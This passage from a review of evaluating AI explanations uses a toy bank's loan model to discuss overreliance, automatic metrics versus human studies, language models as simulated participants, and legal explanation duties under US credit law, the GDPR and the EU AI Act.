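Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over people alone in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002). This is weak evidence that the explanations caused the larger gains, because the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. The analysis, which they call exploratory, tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. A larger gain also doesn't rule out overreliance. In the bank's example, explanations increase the gain from 15 decisions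 to 18 but double the number of times officers abandon a right answer.

AI agents selected the papers for *AutoAnalysis* and extracted the figures. A second AI system from another company found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes extracted from 30 papers, but the researchers describe their own checks as small. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger gains over people alone, which can be a sign that disappointing results went unpublished.

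To evaluate explanations, it is more useful to compare advice with an explanation to the same advice without one. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of such comparisons, found that explanations add only small gains on average. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller still. The type of explanation made no significant difference across studies, which suggests that a bank shouldn't expect much from replacing attributions with counterfactuals.

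The average effect of explanations can be small even when they help in some tasks, because there are others in which they can't. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments. In one, people tried to spot deceptive texts, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their accuracy. In the other, people judged whether texts were positive or negative, and explanations hardly helped. The reanalysis shows that this was because the explanations contained almost no information about the right answer that people didn't already have.

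Before it runs a large study, the bank can check whether an explanation tells officers something they don't already know. An officer who has already noticed the missed payment learns little from an explanation that highlights it. An explanation that points out an unusual combination of income and occupation might add something. *Explanations are a Means to an End* recommends first testing people without explanations, then choosing the explanations that best supply what they lack.

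Information about when the AI is likely to be wrong may be especially useful. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) tested several kinds of information on a classification task. Estimated accuracy was 78.0% without AI, 79.0% with the AI's decisions alone, 82.5% when participants also saw the AI's confidence, and 81.5% when they saw its assessment of itself. Only the last two were significantly better than no AI, and that doesn't establish that they were better than the decisions alone. The groups' ratings of how well they understood the AI did not differ significantly.

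Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, includes a model's confidence in its prediction among explanations of single outputs, but notes that it doesn't directly explain how or why the model made the prediction. Confidence may still be more useful than a list of reasons to an officer who must decide when to check the network, though it would not help a refused applicant.

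### Making people think first

People probably over-rely on AI partly because they treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and don't examine its content. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment that led to this conclusion, and a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent reasons from GPT-4 led people to defer to wrong recommendations. It recommends design features that force people to engage, such as a question about why the recommendation might be wrong.

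Another such feature is the two-stage procedure itself, if officers also have to answer before seeing the recommendation in their daily work. To test it, the bank needs a group that sees the recommendation and explanation immediately. Suppose this group rejects two of the 20 wrong recommendations and accepts 77 of the 80 right ones, for 79 good decisions. The officers in the table, who answered first, rejected four wrong recommendations and accepted 74 right ones, for 78. Answering first would then double the network errors that officers catch but result in one fewer good decision overall.

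Having officers decide before they see the recommendation would also take longer. If an officer needs ten minutes to decide alone and three more to consider the recommendation, 100 applications take nearly 22 hours. If officers who see the recommendation immediately need six minutes per application, the same work takes ten hours. The bank could limit the procedure to large loans or to cases where the network has low confidence, but the network may also be wrong when its confidence is high.

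People may dislike the designs that help them most. In the experiment that *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* cites, when the AI was wrong, people did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. A bank that chose its interface by satisfaction or trust ratings could therefore reject the version that best helps its staff catch errors.

Another remedy is feedback, because people can hardly learn when to rely on an AI system if nobody tells them which of their decisions were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) includes ten studies that gave participants such feedback during the main task. Most involved classification or prediction, and some compared results with and without explanations. In lending, feedback comes slowly because borrowers may take years to default, and the bank never learns whether a refused applicant would have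 repaid. Loan officers could practise on old loans instead, though these include only applicants the bank approved.

The bank could also divide the work, for example by having the network assess the figures while officers check the documents. In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments that divided some of the work showed larger gains over people alone (*p* = 0.005) and better results relative to whichever was stronger alone, people or AI (*p* = 0.031). This finding comes from the same exploratory analysis as the one on explanations, so it also needs a controlled trial.

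Any remedy that demands effort may become less effective over time. *Do people appropriately rely on AI advice?* (2026), a review of recent studies, concludes that engagement is valuable for relying on advice but has a drawback, and that research largely neglects realistic decision-making. An officer who gives careful first answers to 20 applications in a study may become careless by the thousandth application at work. To check for this, the bank could tell officers that it will occasionally add past applications with known outcomes to their queue, then count how many wrong recommendations they accept after six months.

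## Whether automatic scores predict human results

If automatic scores predicted how people respond to explanations, the bank could run far fewer trials with loan officers, which take months. A computer can score thousands of explanations in an afternoon. Several recent studies have tested whether the scores predict human results by collecting both for the same explanations.

### Seven metrics for counterfactuals

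In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), Liedeker, Ell and colleagues compared seven common automatic metrics with people's ratings of 85 counterfactuals. The counterfactuals explained models' predictions of whether a mushroom is poisonous, which of seven obesity levels a person has, and whether a patient has heart disease. A single algorithm generated the counterfactuals, and the team selected 30 for mushrooms, 30 for obesity and 25 for heart disease.

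| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sparsity | The number of features that change |
| Proximity | The total size of the changes |
| Closeness | The average distance from the altered case to its five nearest neighbours in the training data |
| Diversity | How unrelated the changed features are to one another |
| Oracle score | The model's probability for the new outcome, multiplied by a second model's |
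| Trust score | The altered case's distance from the nearest other class, divided by its distance from the predicted class |
| Completeness | The changed features' share of the SHAP scores of the five most important features |

The toy bank's two counterfactuals, a higher income or no missed payment, each change one feature, so they have the same sparsity. Income has an attribution score of +6 and the missed payment has −3, so completeness is 6/9 = 0.67 for the income change and 3/9 = 0.33 for the missed-payment change. None of the seven metrics measures which change the applicant could actually make.

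The study recruited 167 people online. Each person rated 12 counterfactuals, so each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. Participants judged whether the model's prediction was accurate, and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The five answers mostly rose and fell together (Cronbach's alpha was 0.88), so the team also averaged them into a combined score.

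Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score had a significant correlation with the combined score. At 0.31, it accounts for about 9% of the variation. The other six correlations were all weaker than 0.1. Within the separate datasets some were much stronger, but they followed no common pattern:

- For mushrooms, sparsity, diversity, proximity and closeness had negative correlations with several ratings, from −0.38 to −0.64.
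- For obesity, diversity, trust score and completeness had positive correlations with several ratings, from 0.37 to 0.52.
- For heart disease, no correlation was significant.

Diversity's correlation with the human ratings has opposite signs in the first two datasets, so pooling them hides any relationship in each. Some of the significant results may also be due to chance. Seven metrics, six ratings (including the combined score) and three datasets make 126 correlations, of which about six would pass the 5% threshold by chance.

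Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms but richer explanations for obesity. But these preferences may be reversed, because the answers ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the paper doesn't mention reversing the scale. The average for understandability was 1.87, which makes sense as a raw score but would mean "probably not understandable" on a reversed scale. If the correlations also use raw scores, the preferences are the opposite of those reported, though the correlations are just as weak or strong.

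The team then tried to predict the ratings from each of the 127 combinations of metrics, using five kinds of statistical model. They measured success by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average rating. Linear regression averaged −1.25, so its squared errors were about 2.25 times those of guessing the average. Random forests, the best of the five, averaged −0.47. They did better at predicting satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations, where they averaged 0.07 and the best combination, of three metrics, reached 0.33. But using more than three or four metrics made even these predictions worse, and picking the best of 127 results tends to somewhat overstate how well that combination predicts.

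Some of this failure was probably inevitable with only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset. Liedeker and colleagues calculate that the study had an 80% chance of detecting correlations of at least 0.5 within a dataset, or combinations of all seven metrics that explained at least 40% of the variation. Detecting a combination that explained 15% would have taken about 89 counterfactuals per dataset. They argue that a metric good enough to replace human judgment would have shown a large effect. That is fair if the bank wants to replace its trials, but a weaker metric could still help it choose which counterfactuals to try first.

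The study also measured ratings rather than performance, so it can't show whether an applicant who was satisfied with a counterfactual would have known what to do next, or whether following the advice would have led to approval.

### Fidelity and performance

Earlier studies measured people's performance. Colin and colleagues had people learn from heatmaps and then predict an image model's outputs. They found no clear link between the heatmaps' fidelity scores and how accurately people predicted the outputs, and on some datasets higher-scoring heatmaps helped less. Nguyen and colleagues found no relationship between fidelity scores and how well people classified images with an AI's help. Participants often classified images correctly despite poor heatmaps, which suggests that they could recognise what was in the picture without them.

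Both studies compared existing explanation methods, whose heatmaps differ in appearance and complexity as well as in fidelity. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the fidelity themselves. They showed 200 people curves and asked them to predict whether a simulated AI would label each one class A or class B. The answer depended on whether one short section contained an added peak or valley. The rest of the curve had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the heatmap to find the right section. One group's heatmaps marked that section correctly. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted the heatmaps sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the marked area was right. Everyone practised on 20 curves with feedback and was tested on 20 without it.

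| Share of the marked area that was right | Correct predictions in the test | Participants who described the AI's rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%. Reducing fidelity from 100% to 70% clearly hurt performance, but reducing it further to 55% made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive because the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7. A metric that ranked the 70% heatmaps above the 55% ones would be correct, but both would have been almost useless to these participants.

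These results suggest why the earlier studies found so little. Fidelity matters, but real methods may not differ enough for the effect to show. If people's accuracy fell steadily as fidelity dropped from 100% to 70%, two methods five points apart in fidelity would differ by about 2.4 points in accuracy. Given how much participants varied, a study would need roughly 1,000 people per group to detect that difference reliably.

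High fidelity did not guarantee understanding either. Of the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps, only 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves, and many of the others stayed close to chance. Only 12 of the 23 could describe the AI's rule. Self-ratings were a poor guide to performance. In the 55% group, 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's predictions were barely better than guessing. Ratings correlated with performance only in the group with fully correct heatmaps, at 0.28 to 0.43. A metric could therefore predict ratings well and still be a poor predictor of what people can do.

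The experiment involved no real AI model and only one kind of error. Every group also saw a heatmap, so it is unclear whether the bad ones misled people or just failed to help them.

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*. Their 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews with data on fraud, credit and other risks. The explanations were eight versions of the Shapley value that differ in what they substitute for a missing feature, all shown in the same screen layout.

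No version detectably improved the analysts' accuracy compared with no explanation, but three of them raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 49% to 58%. The authors see this as a risk of automation bias, or excessive reliance on a machine. The accuracy estimates are imprecise, though, so a useful improvement remains possible. The version with the highest estimate had an odds ratio of 1.19 (95% confidence interval about 0.8 to 1.7). If analysts were right in 70% of cases without explanations, that interval would correspond to an accuracy of about 66% to 80% with them.

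The versions that did best on automatic metrics were the hardest to read. The version with the best deletion result was the least likely to be rated "clear", followed by the one with the best insertion and sparsity results. According to the paper's abstract, such metrics are "decoupled" from the explanations' usefulness for decisions, but the analysis compared them only with clarity and confidence. It didn't test whether they predict accuracy, and such a test would have shown little because accuracy didn't differ detectably between versions.

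### Why a true explanation can look wrong

Fidelity and plausibility diverge because people judge plausibility by what they know about the world, whereas fidelity depends only on the model. An odd heatmap may mean that the method is faulty, the model is faulty or the viewer is wrong. If a heatmap for the pneumonia detector highlights a corner of the x-ray, the method may have failed, the network may have learned to recognise a label that one hospital prints there, or the corner may contain a real sign of disease that the radiologist doesn't know about.

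A developer can start to tell these cases apart by covering the corner of the x-ray. If the output changes, the heatmap is probably right about the network. The developer can then check whether the network still works on x-rays from hospitals that don't use the label. The radiologist's opinion helps the developer notice that something is odd, but not decide what is at fault.

In *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024), Pinto and Paquette treat an explanation that is faithful but implausible as evidence of a problem with the model. They also argue that an implausible explanation isn't useful, because people can't understand it. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a heatmap that highlights the printed label would be implausible and therefore useless, even though it is what a developer needs. The second claim is more convincing for students or loan applicants,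 who can't repair the model.

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports a study of 327 people in which low-fidelity explanations reduced trust in a moderately accurate system, while high-fidelity ones did not. But the system's accuracy affected trust more than the explanations did, so a fall in trust isn't a reliable sign of a low-fidelity explanation.

### Withholding bad explanations

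*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) describes REX, a filter for poor explanations. When REX predicts that an explanation is poor, the system withholds both the explanation and its own prediction, and a person decides the case. REX learns from examples that combine machine-side quality (fidelity and stability) with human-side quality (whether people find the explanation satisfactory).

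The team first tested REX on five datasets. They labelled an explanation as poor if it was among the 10% least faithful or the 10% least stable, or if it was implausible. They simulated the plausibility judgments with rules about which features ought to matter. They then measured the probability that a filter would score a randomly chosen good explanation above a randomly chosen poor one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. REX scored between 0.67 and 0.99. It beat filters that used fidelity, stability or plausibility alone, although on sleep data it beat the plausibility filter by only 0.77 to 0.76.

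This comparison favours REX because fidelity and stability scores were part of both its input and the definition of a poor explanation. The result still shows that one kind of quality can't replace the others.

The second test used real opinions. Stradiotti and colleagues trained a model to estimate the chance that a football shot would score, and collected five ratings for each of 1,050 explanations from people who knew the sport. REX scored 0.64 at predicting which explanations people would rate as poor. A filter based on the model's own confidence scored 0.46, so the model's certainty about a shot did not predict whether people would accept the explanation. The team had removed explanations on which raters disagreed strongly, which probably made the task easier. The ratings measure only whether people accept an explanation, and a football fan may reject one that correctly describes what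 the model did.

A filter that learns from opinions could hide the explanations that developers most need. Suppose the bank's network relies on an improper feature in 10 of 100 cases, and its explanation method gives a false explanation in 20 of 100, independently of the first problem. Eight explanations then correctly reveal the improper feature, and all eight look odd. If half of the 20 false explanations also look odd, a filter that withholds odd explanations removes 18, including all eight that reveal the improper feature, and lets ten false ones through. The bank should therefore send withheld explanations to its developers instead of discarding them.

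### What should count as the final test

Many researchers regard studies with people as the final standard. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend automatic metrics for debugging but not as a substitute for observing users, and Baer and colleagues want researchers to validate metrics against human results. The argument for this standard is that people use the explanations, and that both studies found good scores did not guarantee good results.

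*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* judges explanations by whether they fit the way people reason. In interviews, ten people described how they recognise fake product reviews, and a language model then wrote explanations around the cues they mentioned. In a later study with 166 participants, these texts did better than highlighted words on understandability, satisfaction and trust, among other qualities. But readers may like an explanation built from their own cues even when the classifier relied on something else, and their ratings can't reveal this.

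For that reason Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, want a separate, mainly algorithmic test of the information an explanation contains. They consider an effective but incorrect explanation dangerous, and a correct but ineffective one only a wasted effort. They compare their approach to software engineering, where programmers test each component alone, then larger modules, then the complete system, and finally the system with users. At the bank, a fidelity test would check the attribution, and a study with officers would check the chart that displays it.

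Sokol and Vogt also argue that a new algorithm for a familiar type of explanation needs only algorithmic validation. They give the example of counterfactuals, which researchers have already tested thoroughly with people. Later evidence counts against this, because analysts found some of the eight Shapley versions much clearer than others, even though all eight were the same type of explanation in the same layout. The components are evidently less independent than the comparison with software suggests, so a new algorithm needs at least a small trial with users.

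A third approach is to train a metric on human judgments. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024) introduced PASTA, a metric that learns from people's ratings of explanations to predict how they would rate new ones. Once trained, it is as easy to run as any other automatic metric. But the human ratings correlated only weakly with ROAD, the fidelity test based on removing pixels, so a method that scores well on PASTA may not be faithful. If developers tuned their methods to maximise such a score, they would be rewarding explanations for persuading people, whether or not those explanations were true. Training the metric on how well people predict the model's behaviour would reduce this risk, though that data takes longer to collect than ratings.

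### Language models as participants

Some researchers keep the design of a human study but replace the people with language models. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (*Beyond Proxy Metrics*, 2026) gave adapted versions of five published studies to 14 models that can process text and images. The studies covered improving a model, learning from explanations, relying on AI, acting on recommendations and engaging with a system. The team tested only whether the models ranked the types of explanation in the same order as people had.

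Simulated participants can rank two explanations correctly even when their scores are wrong. Suppose people predict the bank's network correctly in 70% of cases with explanation A and 60% with explanation B. If the simulated scores are 15 points too high for A and 8 too high for B, they come to 85% and 68%, and A still ranks first. If they are 2 points too high for A and 15 too high for B, they come to 72% and 75%, and the ranking reverses. The ranking stays correct as long as the two errors differ by less than the real gap, so simulated rankings are most reliable when the gap is large. However, researchers can't know the size of the gap or the errors until they test people.

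Kenny and colleagues report positive agreement with the human rankings overall, strongest for models from OpenAI and Qwen. Results for single studies can be weaker. In one of the original experiments, 70 health-care professionals used three kinds of explanation to improve a model's training data. Twelve of the 14 language models produced rankings of the three kinds that correlated positively with the human ranking, but only five had a confidence interval entirely above zero. Half of all possible orders of three items correlate positively with any given order, so a positive correlation alone is weak evidence of agreement.

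A language model's training data may also include material about the subject of a study, or the study itself. One of the five studies originally taught people how a known formula predicts blood alcohol. The researchers expected the models to have learned the formula, so they used invented data with unnamed features instead. This precaution was sensible, but it meant the models did a different task from the people.

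Other tests suggest similar limits. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) used a task in which people rated the accuracy of news headlines. Some models reproduced the direction of the human effects, but others exaggerated or distorted their size. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found that models' responses differed notably from people's when small changes in wording greatly changed a question's meaning. They recommend checking language models against human responses in every new application. Sokol and Vogt doubt that simulated users can produce meaningful results at all, because people use explanations in settings that each differ.

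A further problem, specific to explanations, is that language models can predict another model's output without using the explanation, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns. The evaluator can check for this with the controls used for written explanations, by repeating the simulation without explanations and with explanations from other applications.

Even supporters of these simulations don't propose to abandon studies with people. *ConSim* (2025), which uses language models to test concept-based explanations, describes them as an approximation that can justify later investment in human studies. Kenny and colleagues likewise expect their simulations to complement user testing. The bank could use simulated officers to find confusing instructions and eliminate the weakest of 20 designs before it recruits anyone. It couldn't use them to estimate how many wrong recommendations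 its officers will accept, because that requires the size of an effect, which the simulations don't reliably predict. Running the same model repeatedly also doesn't reproduce the differences between people. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, for example, some participants learned to use a correct heatmap and others never did.

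## Checking explanations against legal duties

The law prescribes what some explanations must contain, regardless of the results of the bank's trials. Statutes don't mention deletion curves or satisfaction scales, so an evaluator has to work out from the text who is entitled to an explanation, what it must contain, and which test would fail if that content were missing or false.

### Refusal notices in American credit law

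The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Regulation B sets out the details, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes an official interpretation of its notice rules, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*. The lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant, and must give the principal reasons for a refusal or say that the applicant can ask for them. Much of the interpretation reads like a specification for a fidelity test:

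- The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
- If a scoring system made the decision, the notice may name only factors the system scored, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- The lender must give the actual reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear.
- The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.

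The first two conditions correspond to correctness and completeness. The third rules out choosing which reasons to disclose by how plausible they seem, so a bank that withheld odd-looking reasons could break the law. It also matters for the dispute about suppressors, because if the application date was a principal reason for a refusal, the notice must name it, even though the date alone carries no information about the applicant's wealth.

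The interpretation accepts two methods for choosing the principal reasons. One finds the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, and the other uses the average of all applicants. With invented averages for the toy bank, the two methods disagree:

| | Points from income | Points from missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 6 | −3 | 3 |
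| Average of applicants who only just passed | 8 | −2.5 | 5.5 |
| Average of all applicants | 7 | −0.5 | 6.5 |

The applicant is 2 points short on income and 0.5 on missed payments compared with those who only just passed, so income comes first. Missed payments come first when the comparison is with everyone, because the applicant is then 1 point short on income and 2.5 on missed payments. The toy bank can list both reasons. But a real model may have 50 factors, and under the interpretation, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, so the choice of method can determine whether someone learns about an error in their file.

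Both methods assume that each factor has its own score, which is true of a points system but not of a neural network. Skadden's *CFPB Applies Adverse Action Notification Requirement* (2024), a law firm's briefing, notes that the official commentary had not changed materially in more than 20 years and did not address AI models. Other methods are acceptable if they produce results substantially similar to those of either official method. But to compute the official result for a neural network, a bank must first choose a way to divide the network's output among the factors, and that choice is what it wants to check.

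The bank can partly check its explanation method by building a points system from the same data and applying the method to it as if it were a black box. Official lists do exist for a points system, so the bank can compare the results with those lists. Shapley values will reproduce the first official list exactly if the reference has the same factor scores as the average applicant who only just passed, because in a purely additive model each factor's share is its difference from the reference, whatever the order of the changes. This test does not check how the method handles interactions between factors, which can lead a notice to omit the most useful correction.

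An explanation that is faithful to the network can also fail to meet the legal duty. When a lender combines a scoring system with human judgement, the reasons must come from the part of the process that the applicant failed. If the network passes an applicant but an officer refuses the loan after reading the file, the notice must give the factors the officer reviewed. Even a perfect attribution for the network would explain the wrong decision. If the score is borderline and the officer refuses after further review, the reasons must come from both the score and the review. The evaluator therefore needs a record of which stage or stages produced each refusal before running any fidelity test.

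Lenders can make a similar mistake with credit scores they buy from other companies. Another statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires them to disclose the key factors that lowered such a score. But according to the CFPB, listing those factors, even accurately, does not satisfy the separate duty to give reasons for the refusal.

### What survived the changes of 2025 and 2026

In a 2022 circular, the bureau confirmed that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to complex algorithms. In a 2023 circular, it warned lenders against relying on the checklist in the official sample forms when none of its reasons fits. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) adds that the bureau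 did not regard the withdrawals as necessarily final.

The circulars had explained a duty that already existed. The law firm Covington's article *CFPB Circular on AI Credit Denials at Odds With Existing Law* (2023) objected to how the second circular applied the rule to AI, but pointed out that the regulation's Appendix C had said for decades that ticking the closest reason on the form is not enough. The appendix still says so in the copy on the website CustomsMobile, which last checked the regulation for updates in August 2026. In the appendix's example, a lender that considers only references from banks and other depository institutions must write "insufficient bank references" instead of ticking "insufficient credit references".

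In April 2026 the bureau issued a final rule amending Regulation B, which took effect on 21 July, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). According to the bureau's summary on its page *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removed the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be unlawful because of its unequal results, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted special credit programmes. The summary mentions no change to refusal notices, and Shanklin and colleagues likewise conclude that the notice requirements remain. The statute, the regulation and the official interpretation therefore still require accurate principal reasons, though it is unclear how actively the bureau will enforce them.

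### Meaningful information under European data protection law

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The case arose after a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

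The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

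"Actually applied" again calls for fidelity, measured on the version of the model that made the decision. The Court's suggestion about different data is close to a counterfactual, which the bank can check by running the model on the altered application. For the toy bank, 10,000 more income would have led to approval, but 5,000 more would not. The applicant learns more about how much income influenced the decision from both facts than from either alone.

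The bank needs to test with people whether an explanation is intelligible. It could show the explanation to 60 people without financial training and ask each whether a change the explanation doesn't mention would alter the decision. If half of the changes would alter it, about 30 people would be right by guessing, so only 33 correct answers would be evidence against the explanation, even if every statement in it were true. An American notice that said only "length of residence" would probably fail this test too, because it wouldn't tell people how their data affected the result.

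The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It may still apply if a bank employee signs off on the decision. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the Court held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In the invented trial of 100 past loans, officers who saw explanations followed the network in 93 cases. An applicant could use such a figure to argue that the decisions were automated in practice.

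In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR that would reword the rule on automated decisions and make it easier to refuse abusive access requests. A bank should check the current text before it finalises its tests.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act adds a right to an explanation that doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. *How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025) quotes the provision, which covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure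 and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so at the bank it matters most when an officer has had a real part in the refusal.

Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues also paraphrase the right as covering the decision's main parameters and the related input data. The text they quote mentions neither, so a bank that based its tests on the paraphrase would be testing compliance with a different duty.

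Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported that month. The duties for systems listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027. The postponed duties are in Chapter III, while Article 86 is in the remedies section of Chapter IX, so its date seems unchanged. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and a lender could argue that it has no effect until the rules for those systems apply. It is prudent to be ready for requests now.

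A feature attribution can't describe the system's role in the decision. The statement "The network advises and an officer decides" may be formally correct, but it would mislead the applicant if officers almost never disagreed with the network. A two-stage trial would measure how much the recommendation changes officers' decisions. The main elements of the decision may also include factors that weren't in the network's input, such as an officer's doubts about a document.

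| Duty | Recipient | Required content | Machine-centred evidence | Human-centred evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Refused applicant | Principal reasons, from factors actually scored or considered | The named factors affected the score, and no more important factor is missing | Applicants can tell which entries in their file to check |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Person subject to an automated decision, on request | Procedure and principles actually applied to their data | The explanation is faithful to the deciding version, and the changes it mentions have the stated effect | People can predict the effect of changes it doesn't mention |
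| AI Act, Article 86 | Person adversely affected by a decision based on a high-risk system, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The factors attributed to the system affected its output | Trials show how far officers follow the system, and applicants can say who or what decided |

The evidence in the first row's last column concerns the purpose of the notice, since Regulation B doesn't require lenders to test whether people understand it. In the second circular, the CFPB described that purpose as preventing discrimination and helping people improve their credit or correct mistakes.

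### Mapping legal terms to technical properties

Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues compare five technical properties of explanations with five legal ones drawn from European law. Two of the legal properties have direct technical counterparts. Truthfulness requires fidelity, accuracy, robustness and homogeneity (equal fidelity across groups of people), and intelligibility corresponds to low complexity.

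The other three legal properties have no matching metric. Normativity means giving the kind and amount of information the relevant law demands, and purposefulness means serving that law's aims. In the authors' scheme, both guide the choice of explanation method at the start and the review of the result at the end. Accessibility, or how easily people can obtain the explanation, isn't a property of the explanation itself. The authors think all five legal properties are qualitative and can't be measured numerically. That seems right for the final legal judgement, though numbers can still be evidence for parts of it, such as whether readers understood a notice.

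One of their matches needs care. They define accuracy as how often an explanation's own predictions agree with the true outcomes, and say it is always lower than the model's, but it can be higher. Suppose the bank's network is right about 80 of 100 loans, and a simple surrogate model agrees with it on all of those and on 10 of its 20 errors. The surrogate agrees with the network on 90 loans, so its fidelity is 90%. Its accuracy is also 90%, because it is right about the 10 loans where it differs from the network. It therefore misdescribes what the network did in those 10 cases. Some of them may be wrongful refusals, where the applicant most needs to know what the network did. Fidelity is the relevant measure for a duty to report the factors actually used.

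In *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI* (2025), Krutský, Němeček and colleagues start from the AI Act's high-risk areas and the person who receives the explanation. They reduce an earlier list of 17 properties to six. Twelve of the 17 came from Nauta and colleagues, and Fresz and colleagues had added the other five because of legal practice. Faithfulness matters in every case. For decisions about access to resources such as loans, they add verifiability, which lets experts compare the explanation with what they know, and actionability, which means the explanation suggests how to change the outcome. A person who wants to change a decision also needs an intuitive explanation.

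The scheme is useful for drawing up a shortlist, but its properties are not legal requirements. Article 86 doesn't require an explanation to suggest how to get a different decision, and Krutský and colleagues acknowledge a dispute over whether the Act requires explanation methods at all. Verifiability is also risky if experts treat an explanation as defective when it contradicts what they know, since a lender may have to disclose a reason that makes no sense to those experts.

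Krutský and colleagues discard two properties that are important in law. They leave out counterability, which is whether people have a way to object, because it belongs to the system as a whole. No score for a heatmap or a counterfactual could measure it. They drop constancy, the requirement that an explanation can be stored, because any computer can save its data. But a bank may not have saved the explanation. If an applicant asks about a refusal from last year and the bank has since retrained its network, a faithful explanation of the new network may be false of the old decision.

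### When the law and the metrics disagree

A refusal notice can comply with Regulation B and still be a poor explanation. "Length of residence" may be accurate, but someone who has lived at the same address for two years can't tell from that reason how long would have been enough. The official interpretation gives no evidence for its advice on four reasons, so the advice doesn't establish how many reasons people can use. A study with applicants might support a different number.

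An explanation can also meet quality criteria but fail a legal duty. "You would have been approved with 10,000 more income" is true of the toy bank's applicant, changes only one feature and is easy to understand, so it would do well on most tests of counterfactuals. But if the bank chooses reasons by comparing the applicant with all applicants, the missed payment is the largest shortfall, and a notice that leaves it out may omit a principal reason. A notice that arrives after the deadline also breaks the rules, even if its content is good.

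A true explanation can be evidence of an unlawful decision. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues distinguish explaining a decision (describing how it came about) from justifying it (showing that it was lawful). If an attribution correctly shows that the network deducted points because the applicant was a woman, it should get a high fidelity score, but the bank has a legal problem that a better explanation can't solve.

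None of the three duties sets a numerical pass mark, and an average is a poor test of compliance because each applicant has an individual right. If a bank tests the counterfactuals in 1,000 refusal letters and finds that 97% are true, its explanation method is good by the standards of most research papers, but it has given 30 people false information. Because this kind of claim can be checked individually, the bank can run the model on each altered application before sending the letter and hold back any letter whose claim is false.

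## Measuring fairness, contestability and misuse

A bank can send every applicant a lawful notice and still explain its decisions better to some groups than to others. Its notices may also fail to help anyone correct a mistake, or reveal more about its customers than it intended. These problems mostly affect decision subjects, so the evaluator often needs records of what happened to real applicants as well as computations and user studies.

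### Whether some groups get worse explanations

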